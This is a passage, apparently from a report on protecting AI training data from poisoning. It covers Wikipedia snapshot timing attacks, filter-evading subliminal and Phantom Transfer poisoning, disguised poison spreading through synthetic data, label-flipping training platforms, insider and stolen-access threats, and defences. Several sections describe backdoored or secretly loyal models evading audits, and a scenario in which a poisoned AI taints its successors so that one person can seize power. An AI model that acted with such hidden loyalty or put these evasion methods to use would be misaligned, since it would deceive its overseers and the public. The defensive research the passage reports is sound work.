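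The attack depends on timing, and Wikipedia's snapshot schedule made it easy to predict. When the team studied it, the snapshot program copied the English articles twice a month in a fixed order, taking nearly a day each time, and Wikipedia published its progress. Using earlier snapshots, the team could predict when the program would reach most articles to within about 30 minutes. The team also measured how long volunteers took to undo edits over 18 months. About 32% of those edits had lasted more than an hour before volunteers undid them.

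An edit fails if it comes too late for the snapshot, or so early that a volunteer undoes it first. The share of malicious edits that end up in the snapshot is therefore the average, over all articles, of

(1 if the edit comes before the copy, otherwise 0) × (1 − chance that someone undoes it before the copy).

The team estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would end up in a snapshot if the attacker timed them as well as possible. The team made no edits itself. The calculation used cautious assumptions about timing but left out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its power to block users. At 6.5%, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles in one snapshot would have to make about 3,850 edits in roughly a day, which would be hard to hide. An attack on a narrow subject could need far fewer edits.

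Wikipedia editions in smaller languages are often easier targets. Across 35 non-English editions, the estimated share that an attacker could poison ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 were more vulnerable than the English edition. Snapshots of smaller editions take less time and vary less, so an attacker can predict their timing better. Developers working in these languages also depend more on Wikipedia because they have less other text to use.

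Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, which would force an attacker to keep a bad edit in place for much longer. If volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism and the copying is spread randomly over 24 hours, an edit made at a random time has about a 10% chance (2.5/24) of being copied.

Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. Volunteers undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the share that survives would fall from half to a tenth. If Wikipedia applied everyone's corrections, an attacker could use the waiting period to delete accurate text.

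Unlike the hash, a delay works by giving reviewers more time, so it depends on them catching bad edits. It helps least with articles that few people watch and languages with few volunteers. An attacker with many accounts can restore a bad edit each time someone removes it. A longer delay also doesn't help if an edit is too subtle for anyone to notice.

An ordinary crawl of the web has no approved original to compare with and no community of editors to correct malicious changes, so neither repair suits it. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could accept a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker could get around this by buying many domains.

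### Official guidance and its adoption

Much of this advice is now official. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is a guide that the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 together with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It cites the $60 price and the 6.5% estimate and calls both attacks "reasonably straightforward". The agencies ask for the following:

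- Curators should attach a hash to every raw item, download the items again from time to time, and remove or re-examine any that have changed.
- Developers should check the hashes when they download the data and discard whatever fails.
- Anyone who revises a dataset should sign the revision.
- Developers should record where data came from and what happened to it, in a log that allows additions but no deletions. They should stop a training run if the database fails its security check.
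- Collectors such as Wikipedia should randomise their snapshots or hold back edits until someone has reviewed them.
- Suppliers of datasets and models should certify that their data contains no known malicious material.

The guide advises organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now. The agencies also concede that some edits look valid to human reviewers and still affect a model, and that they can't yet prescribe exact methods for filtering. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when these are few, but this is doubtful because extra clean text did not stop the 250-document backdoor described earlier.

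CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guide, which has no legal force. These organisations mostly use datasets and models that others have built. They can demand hashes and signatures from their suppliers, but the volunteers and researchers who maintain many public lists are under no such pressure.

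The best count of how many datasets provide hashes is older than the guide. It dates from about 2023, so it cannot show how common hashes are in 2026. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six datasets came with SHA-256 hashes of their images, among them LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M. The team also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But the well-publicised warning did not make hashes standard for new datasets, since three large ones released after the team first published its findings, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had none.

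### When every item is correct

In clean-label poisoning, an attacker adds only correctly labelled examples, chosen so that together they teach the model a false connection. For example, someone could contribute 1,000 genuine photographs of huskies, all taken in snow. A reviewer who looks at them one by one should approve them all, but a model may learn to call any dog in the snow a husky. A hash doesn't help here, because it can only confirm that a developer has received exactly what the curator approved.

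Reading each item more carefully cannot help, because no item is wrong. A reviewer who looks at the collection as a whole has a better chance. Either a count of how many huskies stand in snow or a record showing that one contributor supplied all the pictures would reveal the problem. But it is hard to know what to count, because a dataset has far more possible patterns than anyone can list.

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) argue that a statistical test can find poison without knowing the pattern in advance. An attack works only if the poisoned data differs from clean data in some way, and they prove that this difference is detectable. Their result mainly concerns triggers in labelled data and covers attackers with unlimited computing power. On two standard sets of small images, one of traffic signs, their test's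 error rates were within 1.2 percentage points of the best existing method's.

The proof is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it shows only that the test does better than guessing and it assumes a source that was clean at some point. A company that receives similar data from the same supplier every month could use the test to notice a change, provided the early deliveries were clean, but a developer who has just crawled the web has no clean period to compare with. Esfandiari and colleagues also expect an engineer inspecting a large image dataset by hand to miss a typical trigger, although they know of no study that has tested this.

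### Filters that were told the target

Language models can pass on preferences through text that looks innocent. In the 2025 experiments on subliminal learning by Cloud and colleagues, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises, a model sometimes picked up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentioned it. A filter that searches for mentions of the trait would therefore find nothing.

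It is not settled how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) also found the effect in ordinary language. When a model that preferred a certain animal paraphrased other people's sentences, models trained on the paraphrases acquired the preference. For dolphins, the preference rose by 19.1 percentage points when the sentences were unrelated to the animal and by 18.1 points when they contradicted the preference. Most evidence of this kind comes from cases in which the same model wrote the text and learned from it, and results are mixed when the models differ.

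Phantom Transfer, the attack by Draganov and colleagues that made models name a chosen favourite, works between different models and survived all 11 data-level defences tested. Some were unrealistically strong. In one, a language model judge read the dataset with a full description of the attack, the name of the target and examples of what to look for. The table gives results for a dataset that favoured the United Kingdom. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, named the country as its favourite after training on the remaining data.

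| Defence | Poisoned examples removed | Names the UK as favourite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove 10% at random, for comparison | 10% | 50% |
| Remove examples with unusual word frequencies, using a clean version of the dataset as the reference | 5.4% | 52% |
| Remove whatever the fully informed judge flags | 5.8% | 56% |
| Have another model paraphrase every answer | none | 44% |

Each percentage in the last column comes from only 50 questions, so the differences between the rows may be due to chance. Models trained on clean data almost never gave the answer. Paraphrasing worked better in some other tests. In one, it cut GPT-4.1 Mini's mentions of Ronald Reagan from 78% to 24%, which is still far above the level of a clean model.

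The filters caught every example of an older backdoor that relied on an odd inserted word, and the informed judge also caught every example in several subtler attacks. Phantom Transfer gave them little to detect. One example in the pro-UK dataset asks for 15 degrees Celsius in Fahrenheit, and the answer is 59°. Versions of the two filters that didn't know the target flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset, so they removed clean examples about as readily as poisoned ones. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* acknowledges that even with the target in mind, the researchers cannot locate the poison in the data.

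Human reviewers would probably do no better, but nobody has formally tested them on this data. The team read the data and found nothing suspicious. Tracing the bias back from the trained model is also difficult. One method is data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, but *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that it does not reliably filter out subliminal learning.

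The main tests used entirely poisoned datasets, but the team found in the other experiments described earlier that clean data weakens the attack. This matters more to a developer than the failure of the filters, because taking only a small share of the fine-tuning data from any one supplier gives some protection even if nobody can recognise the poison. This works only if the suppliers really are separate, and it may work less well against a backdoor. Draganov and colleagues used a half-clean dataset to make models favour Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan, although the reverse combination worked much worse.

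Testing the finished model helps somewhat. When the team asked poisoned models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, a judge model found something odd in every evaluation, but it also did so in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Petri, an automated tool that questions a model over several steps, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Direct questions were much less effective when the preference depended on a trigger.

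It may be better to check the model that wrote the data than the data itself. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording where synthetic data comes from and testing the model that produced it for unwanted traits. If a model is openly biased, testing it can be much easier than finding traces of the bias in 50,000 short answers. But these records have to be accurate. If a contributor submits a model's answers as their own, the developer won't know there is a model to test.

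### Poison from another model's answers

Many developers now train on synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. The model that wrote the data may have been poisoned without its owner's knowledge. Suppose company A trains a model on a dataset containing unnoticed poison. Company B asks this model thousands of ordinary questions and trains its own model on the answers. Company B's model could end up with the poison even though nobody attacked company B.

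Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested how often a poisoned model reproduces planted content in the synthetic data it generates. They poisoned 2% of the fine-tuning data for an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, had it answer questions, and counted the answers that contained the planted content. With ordinary attacks, the content appeared in at most 1.1% of the synthetic answers, and often in none, even when the model showed the planted behaviour in 100% of direct tests.

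This is because company B's questions seldom touch the poisoned subject. A model that praises Donald Trump whenever someone mentions him won't do so while solving equations. In the question collections that Liang and colleagues examined, at most 0.24% of questions related to the subjects of their attacks. The attacker also gains little by poisoning more of company A's data, because company B still chooses the questions. A backdoor spreads even less easily if its trigger is a string of characters that no ordinary question contains.

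A small share of poisoned answers could still matter when the bias has no trigger. Tulu-3, the largest general collection examined, has 939,343 questions, and 0.24% of them is about 2,250. If the poisoned model answered all of these with the same slant, company B's data on that subject would be almost entirely poisoned. The tests used only a few thousand examples, too few to show whether this would happen in a large synthetic dataset.

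The team also designed an attack that places the planted text inside otherwise ordinary training examples, so the model learns to repeat it in answers on unrelated subjects. The table compares the results with those for ordinary poisoned answers. In the disguised version, the surrounding words lead into the planted text more naturally.

| What the attacker plants | Ordinary poisoned answers | Designed to spread, highest result | Designed to spread, disguised |
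| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Praise for a politician | 0.20% | 85.6% | 23.0% |
| A false mathematical fact | 0.22% | 62.4% | 14.5% |
| A recommendation for one company | 0.06% | 87.8% | 58.0% |

*Share of synthetic answers that contain the planted text.*

Variants of five known backdoor attacks put planted text in 22% to 79% of synthetic answers, compared with less than 0.5% for the originals. Liang and colleagues report that the second model showed the behaviour about as strongly as the first. But in some cases the attack had become less effective in the first model, with its success rate falling from 99.5% to 57% in one backdoor test. The test conditions also favoured the attacker, because the questions for the synthetic data came from the same collections as the poisoned examples.

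More reviewing would help here and would take little work. The repetition that spreads the attack also makes it easy to notice. If 14.5% of the answers contain a false mathematical fact, a reviewer who reads 20 random answers has a 96% chance of seeing at least one, and a claim about a constant looks strange in an unrelated answer. Company B can also search for sentences that recur across many subjects. It should do both before training, because otherwise its own model will pass the text on again.

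Company A has a harder task because only 2% of its examples are poisoned. One filter looked for sudden jumps in perplexity, which might mark where someone had inserted text. It caught 87% of the poisoned examples when the attacker inserted the text at random points, but only 29% when the attacker chose the points carefully and disguised the text. In both cases it also flagged 13.6% of clean examples.

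Reading the answers will not reveal a preference that spreads without appearing in the text. Liang and colleagues counted only answers that contained the planted words, so their low figures for ordinary attacks do not rule out subliminal learning or something like Phantom Transfer. Using a model from a different company to write the data may not prevent this kind of transfer. Cloud and colleagues found almost no subliminal transfer when a Qwen model was trained on GPT-4o's output. But in Draganov and colleagues' tests, data from a Google model made another Qwen model name Reagan as its favourite 96% of the time and a Llama model 74% of the time.

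Company B therefore has to examine the first model as well as its answers. It can question that model about subjects an attacker might care about, including subjects missing from its own list of questions. It can also ask company A what went into the model. The NSA guide tells buyers to get an assurance that a model's training data contained no known compromised data, and to be cautious about using a model without one. But a supplier that has never looked for poisoned data can truthfully say it knows of none, so company B should also ask which checks the supplier ran and what those checks could detect.

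## When the curator is compromised

A dishonest curator can approve poisoned data, publish its hashes and sign the release, and every check the developer runs will pass. Curation concentrates trust in fewer people. An attacker needs three of five voters to control one label, and three again for the next item, but needs only the curator to control a dataset that one person approves. An insider may also be able to bypass the filters. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) estimate that an outsider has to plant about 287 million tokens to get a backdoor past a filter that catches 99.9% of poison, while someone who can add data after the filter has run needs only about 287,000.

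A compromised curator can poison the data for everyone who trains on it, and they may know little about who curated it. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues pointed out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) that as datasets grew, developers had to automate and outsource curation, often without trustworthy human supervision.

An attacker can gain a curator's powers in four ways:

- A maintainer does good work until the project trusts them, then abuses that trust.
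- A thief uses an honest curator's account or access key.
- A company that labels data or trains models for others alters the data it handles.
- An insider who already has permission to change the data turns dishonest.

### Two years of good work

The attack on XZ Utils, discovered in 2024, is a well-documented example from software, rather than training data, of a maintainer who earned trust and abused it. XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that many versions of the Linux operating system include. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan took control.

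| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| October 2021 | Tan sends the project a first, harmless change |
| April to June 2022 | Two other names complain about slow progress and press Collin to hand over the project |
| December 2022 | Tan can now change the code directly |
| March 2023 | Tan publishes a release for the first time |
| February 2024 | Tan adds a backdoor and publishes a version that contains it |
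| March 2024 | Andres Freund, a software developer, discovers the backdoor and announces it |

The messages pressing Collin probably came from sybil accounts, since many of the senders' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet. The Intercept (2024) reports that Tan, as co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval. The backdoor would have let the attacker run any command on an affected computer without logging in. CNCF TAG Security's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* lists Fedora, Debian, Kali Linux, openSUSE and Arch Linux among the systems that passed on the compromised versions, though their maintainers had done nothing dishonest.

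Freund found the backdoor about five weeks after its release because logins on his system were using too much processing power, as he explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). A poisoned dataset would probably give no such sign, because a backdoored model needs no more computing power than a clean one.

A volunteer-run dataset is vulnerable to the same approach. A newcomer could write useful cleaning scripts for a year, take over the releases and later add poisoned data. Tan took about 14 months to gain direct access and added the backdoor about 14 months after that. A probation period, even one that requires real work, would only delay someone this patient.

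### Stolen access

At first, Freund could not be certain that Tan was responsible. In a passage that Delalande (2024) quoted in a reply on the same mailing list, Freund wrote that the person making the changes was either directly involved or had a badly compromised system. He thought the second less likely because that person had discussed the supposed fixes on several lists. Someone who stole an account and stayed quiet would leave fewer such clues, and the records would point to the account's honest owner.

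There seems to be no public case of someone using a stolen account to poison an AI training set. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical one, set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers trick engineers at an AI company into revealing their passwords. The officers use the passwords to study the company's data filters, then fill public code repositories with poisoned code that the filters will accept. They never edit the dataset from inside, so a record of internal edits would show nothing unusual. A developer therefore also has to restrict who can read the filtering rules.

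### A hostile training platform

Developers without much expertise can give their preference data to a platform that trains the model for them. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) tested what a malicious platform could do. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a common way of training on preference data. The customer in their experiment wanted a model that produced less hate speech. The platform picked out comparisons involving hate speech and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some or all of them. It left the remaining data alone, so a customer working on another subject would have noticed nothing.

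The dataset had 6,192 comparisons, and the platform's classifier marked a quarter of them as involving hate speech. Reversing all the marked comparisons reduced one reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. Reversing a quarter of the marked comparisons, about 390, reduced the first model's accuracy by about two percentage points and the second's by about one.

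A small drop in overall accuracy can hide a large change on one subject. If a quarter of the test comparisons also involved hate speech, and the first model's entire 6.7-point loss came from them, its accuracy on that subject fell by about 27 points. On a separate set of texts related to hate speech, the poisoned reward models generally gave higher scores than the clean ones.

Entezami and Naseh then used the reward models to train three sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Even when the platform had reversed only a quarter of the hate-speech comparisons, a clean reward model scored the trained models' answers noticeably differently. The scores tended to fall, most clearly when the platform had reversed all the comparisons, but the pattern varied between models. It is harder to tell how much worse the answers were, because nobody read them systematically and the clean reward model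 was right only about two thirds of the time. The models were also small, all with fewer than a billion parameters.

A majority vote does not help, because the platform changes the labels after the crowd has voted. But the customer still has the original data. If the platform returns the reward model, the customer can check, subject by subject, whether it scores the answers that people chose higher than the ones they rejected. The customer could also train a small reward model elsewhere on the same data and compare the two.

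### Insiders and secret loyalties

There also seems to be no public case of an employee deliberately poisoning an AI company's training data. Banerjee and Aarne consider insider attacks moderately likely, because insiders already have access and know where monitoring is weak, though the threat of prosecution is a deterrent. The most likely targets are fine-tuning and preference data, which come mostly from private sources that outsiders can't reach and which companies probably check less thoroughly than web text. Executives are a particular risk because they can often override security controls and influence internal investigations. Junior engineers have less authority, but they work directly with the data and may attract less attention.

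Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers what such access could be worth in future. Forethought is a research organisation that has also written about how AI could help a small group seize power. Its concern is a secret loyalty, which makes a model covertly serve one person or group while it appears to work normally. The argument has four steps:

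1. An employee, an outside hacker or a misaligned AI system adds poisoned data that makes a company's model secretly loyal to someone.
2. The company comes to rely on the model for almost all of its AI research.
3. The model tampers with the training of later models so that they share its loyalty.
4. The company's most capable systems all serve the same person and eventually help that person take power.

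Forethought assumes that such attacks could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. The argument also requires the loyalty to stay hidden through every audit and the first model to influence its successors without anyone noticing. The loyalty could be a backdoor that an insider activates after testing.

In Forethought's preferred defence, an AI company prevents anyone from secretly replacing a model in use, audits each finished model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data. The record is meant to stop an attacker from slipping in data that nobody has checked, and auditors can use it when they examine the model. Forethought suspects that leading companies currently do only the audits. If so, an insider wouldn't need to poison any data, because replacing the model with a disloyal one would be easier. Forethought thinks companies will more likely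 than not have all three protections by the time the danger is serious, since capable AI could help build them.

The piece describes itself as a rough research note and states that Forethought is "less confident in its methods and conclusions". There are also reasons to doubt parts of its argument. Banerjee argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026) that defenders have structural advantages but still have work to do. He and Aarne also judge that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme for an attacker, and that it is unclear whether poisoned pretraining data could teach anything so precise. The doubt about pretraining data matters less when the attacker is an insider, who can choose the fine-tuning examples directly.

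Forethought also guessed in January 2026 that testing a model from the outside could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's systems. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, reported less encouraging results in May. They trained three open models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, to serve one politician's interests in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. The loyal behaviour appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to trigger it. Five kinds of fixed test found nothing unless the auditors already knew which politician the model favoured. Even then, the best detection rate was 17% of attempts.

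Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had a language model read 100 random conversations from each of several datasets and rate how worrying each one was. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven conversations given the highest rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three given the highest rating was. These counts are tiny, and the poisoned conversations showed the unwanted behaviour openly, which made them easier to recognise than disguised ones. The planted loyalty was also much simpler than the strategic scheming that Forethought fears. Still, the experiment supports keeping a complete copy of the training data, because auditors cannot search data that the company has not kept.

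### Requiring more than one approval

Suppose that a dataset has three curators, and that an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling each of them, independently of the others. If any one curator may admit data, the attacker needs only one, and the probability of having at least one is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

With a single curator it would be 5%, so adding two colleagues who can each admit data nearly triples the risk. If two curators must agree, the attacker needs at least two of the three, which has a probability of

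3 · 0.05² · 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%.

This depends on the curators being independent, which is hard to achieve. Three curators with the same employer may use the same login system and answer to the same executive. If all three review documents with the same AI model, they also share its faults, as labellers do. The last column of the table assumes a 1% chance that a single event lets the attacker compromise all three curators, with each curator's total risk still at 5%.

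| Rule for admitting data | Risk if curators are independent | Risk with a 1% shared failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| All three | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The shared failure doubles the risk under the two-person rule. It matters even more when all three curators must approve, because adding approvals cannot bring the risk below 1% if the same event would compromise everyone. Requiring all three also lets one corrupt curator block any item, so the 14.3% risk returns as a risk of blocked items. Choosing curators from different organisations, with separate accounts and different review tools, is better but slower and more expensive.

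The calculation also assumes that honest curators recognise poison, but they may miss it. Shortly after adding the backdoor to XZ Utils, Tan wrote a change with a tiny error that disabled a security feature. Collin is recorded as having accepted the change, and he probably missed the error.

Separating collection from approval applies the same idea to different jobs, so the person who gathers the data cannot approve it and the person who approves it cannot add to it. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of controlling each person, the chance of controlling both is 0.25%. Tan held all the roles needed for the attack on XZ Utils, writing changes, accepting them and publishing releases. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing the filtering work between teams so that no ordinary insider understands all of it. They acknowledge that this can produce worse filters and gives more power to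 the few people who see the whole process.

### Records that the curator cannot rewrite

An append-only log, like the one the NSA guide recommends, can also record who added each item and who approved it. The log can't stop a corrupt curator from approving poisoned data, but it lets the developer find everything else that person approved. XZ Utils had a public history of changes and emails, which is why a detailed account of Tan's work could appear three days after Freund's announcement.

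The log is useful only if it records every item added to the dataset. Freund reported that one part of the XZ backdoor was in the packaged releases but not in the public history of the code. A dataset maintainer could similarly add 250 documents while packaging the final files, without logging them. To prevent this, the training system should refuse any item that has no entry in the log, and someone other than the curators should control the log.

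A large company can afford to store the training data itself. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a very large model trained on 100 trillion tokens, which would take up about 400 terabytes at four bytes per token. But they expect that recording the model's full state at every training step would cause major storage problems. They also warn that many of these safeguards slow down everyday work, which discourages companies from adopting them.

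### Rebuilding the dataset

Outsiders can catch undeclared additions if the curator publishes the raw sources and the programs that turn them into the finished dataset. Anyone with enough computing power can then rebuild the dataset and compare it with the official release. A document that appears only in the release needs an explanation. A signature can't replace this comparison, because the attacker may hold the key. Liguori (2024) warned on the mailing list that the XZ attacker clearly had the key and so could have altered older releases too.

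Comparing a release with its public code is useful only if the two should match exactly. Releases of XZ Utils normally contained files that were missing from the public code, so one more, malicious file did not look suspicious. After the backdoor was discovered, Arch Linux began building the software from the public code instead. A dataset curator can avoid the same ambiguity by fixing every random choice and publishing a reason for each manual change.

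Rebuilding works only if the curator has archived the original sources and can legally share them. It also does not detect poison that was already in the declared sources, because an outsider who runs the same programs on the same poisoned web page will get the same poisoned document and conclude that the release is correct.

### Letting auditors inside

A company that can't publish its data can let outside auditors examine it on the company's premises. The auditors can choose items at random, trace each one to its source, and check whether the two people who approved it really looked at it. They can also compare the list of logged items with the files used in training, and test the filters by periodically planting known malicious examples, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend. A filter that suddenly lets these examples through may have been tampered with. The examples must never reach training,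 so the auditors have to keep their own list of them and confirm that each one has been removed.

Labelling companies and training platforms need the same scrutiny. Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to treat data from outside suppliers with extra caution, but note that suppliers still lack good ways to prove that nobody has altered it. Meanwhile, a developer can send the same sample to two unrelated suppliers, or include hidden test questions, and look for differences concentrated on one subject.

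An auditor should not depend on the executives whose conduct is under review. If the chief executive can choose the auditor, limit what they see and suppress their report, the audit offers little protection against the most powerful insider. Reporting to the company's board or to a public body would help. But auditors who know the filtering rules and can access the data are also attractive targets, and an attacker who steals an auditor's account can study the filters as easily as one who steals an engineer's. So auditors should be able to read the data but not change it, and the company should log what they read.

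## Combining a small curated set with a large crowd

A small team can carefully check a few thousand items, while a crowd can produce millions of unchecked ones. A developer can use the checked items to identify which part of the crowd to trust, even when most of the crowd is hostile. A developer without any trusted items can still limit the damage by training separate models on separate parts of the data.

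### When honest raters are a minority

A majority vote fails once most raters are hostile. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that a manager can still find the good items by rating a small number personally. In their setting, workers rate items that other workers have written, on a scale from 0 to 1. A share α of the workers is reliable. The rest can rate however they like, work together, and know exactly how the reliable workers behave. The manager wants to keep the best items, which make up a share β of the total. The idea behind the method is as follows:

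1. Give each worker a random selection of items to rate.
2. Once those ratings are in, have the manager rate some random items too.
3. Look for large groups of workers who prefer the same items.
4. Compare each group with the manager's ratings, and keep the items preferred by the group that agrees best.

If 20% of the workers are reliable, they form one of at most five groups of that size. The manager therefore only has to choose among these groups, which takes far less work than judging every worker or item.

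Without the manager's ratings, it would be impossible to tell which group of workers is honest. If 200 of 1,000 workers are honest, an attacker can make another 200 agree with each other just as closely about a different set of items.

Finding the groups is difficult because workers seldom rate the same items. Two people who each rate 50 of 100,000 items will usually have none in common. The algorithm therefore estimates which items each worker would favour if they rated everything, assuming that the crowd contains only a few distinct patterns of taste. It also lets every worker favour the same number of items, so a spammer can't gain influence by giving half the dataset the top rating.

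The proof assumes that reliable workers make independent mistakes and rank items roughly as the manager would. Under these conditions, the method has a 99% chance of selecting items whose average quality is within ε of the best possible selection, provided that

ratings per worker ≥ constant × 1 ÷ (β · α³ · ε⁴),

ratings by the manager ≥ constant × log(1 ÷ (α · β · ε)) ÷ (β · ε²).

If there are as many workers as items, neither the number of ratings per worker nor the number by the manager depends on the size of the dataset. With α and β both at 20% and ε at 0.1, the formulas give 6.25 million ratings per worker, which is more than anyone could do, and about 2,800 by the manager. These are not real estimates of the work, because the proof does not specify the constants. Steinhardt and colleagues think the workers' requirement can probably be reduced, and a formula they consider plausible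 would give about 800 ratings per worker. The manager's requirement is already close to the minimum.

The formulas also show that false accounts can't outvote the honest workers but can greatly increase the number of ratings the guarantee requires. If 900 honest workers face 3,600 false accounts, α is 20%. Adding another 4,500 false accounts, for $450 at ten cents each, would reduce α to 10%. The manager would need only about 12% more ratings, but the bound on ratings per worker would rise eightfold.

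A guarantee about average quality doesn't rule out a backdoor. If the manager keeps 100,000 items and ε is 0.01, up to 1,000 of them could be worthless, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in the pretraining experiments. The method also can't help if neither the honest raters nor the manager recognise the poisoned items.

### Several possible answers

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, extended the idea from ratings to other kinds of data. For example, suppose a developer has 1,000 estimates of some quantity. The 300 honest estimates lie close to 70, while an attacker has placed 300 near 20 and 400 near 40. The average is 43 and the median is about 40, so both are badly wrong. An algorithm that looks for clusters can return three candidates, 20, 40 and 70. If the developer then obtains one verified estimate of 68, the answer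 is clearly 70.

False data that resembles the honest data can move the answer only slightly, and false data far from it forms a separate cluster. A hostile majority can therefore add wrong answers to the list of candidates but can't remove the right one.

The formal result covers points described by *d* numbers each. If a share α of the points is honest, their spread in any direction is at most σ, and there are at least *d* ÷ α points in total, the algorithm almost always returns a list of roughly 1 ÷ α candidates. At least one is within

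constant × σ · √(log(2 ÷ α) ÷ α)

of the true average. Leaving out the constant, this is 2.5σ when 30% of the data is honest, 5.5σ at 10% and 23σ at 1%. When at least 51% is honest, one candidate is enough.

The number of verified points needed to choose among *m* candidates is proportional to log *m*. Each extra point makes it less likely that a wrong candidate fits all of them by chance, so nine candidates need only about twice as many points as three. In some settings, a single verified point is enough.

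The verified points have to come from the same source as the honest data. A curator who checks only easy cases may choose a candidate that is wrong about hard ones. Whoever controls the verified sample also decides which candidate wins. But a corrupt curator can choose only from the list of candidates, and so cannot pick an answer with no support in the data unless accomplices or false accounts supply some.

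These theorems are a long way from a method for training chatbots. They require a convex loss, meaning a measure of error with no false low points where training could get stuck, and neural networks don't have one. Charikar and colleagues also show that, for one common way of sorting items into two classes, their bound is so loose that a program that learned nothing would satisfy it. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced inaccurate candidates, so the final answer was poor even after trusted data had identified the best candidate.

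### Splitting the data between models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limited what poisoned examples can do without using any trusted data. Their method has three steps:

1. Use a hash of each example to assign it to one of *k* parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Ask all the models each question and return the most common answer.

The hash depends only on the example itself, so adding a poisoned example changes one part and leaves the others alone. It can therefore change at most one model's vote. If the winning answer has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, the number of added or removed examples that can't change the result is

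(*n*₁ − *n*₂) ÷ 2, rounded down,

with a small correction for ties.

For example, suppose that 100 models vote on a photograph. Seventy vote for "stop sign", 25 for "speed limit" and five for other answers. The formula gives (70 − 25) ÷ 2 = 22.5, which rounds down to 22. If an attacker corrupts 22 of the "stop sign" models so that they switch to "speed limit", "stop sign" still wins by 48 votes to 47. With 23 corrupted models, it loses by 47 to 48. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the new version may fall into a different part. The attacker can therefore add 22 examples or alter 11 without changing the answer.

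The guarantee holds even if the data already contains poison. A developer who sees a vote of 70 to 25 knows that removing up to 22 poisoned examples would not have changed the result. The answer may still be wrong, because the guarantee concerns only whether poison changed it. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), this kind of voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data.

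More parts allow more votes, but each model then learns from fewer examples. The table shows how many added or removed examples Levine and Feizi's method could tolerate while guaranteeing the right answer on half of the test images.

| Training images | Parts | Changes tolerated | Accuracy without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
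| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |

Digits are easy enough that a model can learn them from 20 or 50 examples. For photographs and traffic signs, splitting the data into more parts weakened the models so much that the guarantee shrank too. With *k* parts, the method can tolerate at most *k* ÷ 2 changes. If a model needs 1,000 examples to learn a task, 50,000 examples make only 50 useful parts, and the limit is 25 changes. This limit may be unavoidable, since *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that the method comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The argument depends on an unproved conjecture and on using the most data-efficient models.

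The results are much better when the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then train on all the pictures without their labels, and each learns labels only from its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version tolerated 392 false labels among the 50,000 photographs and was still 89.0% accurate. It suits a dataset with pictures from a trusted curator and labels from a crowd.

### Counting contributors instead of examples

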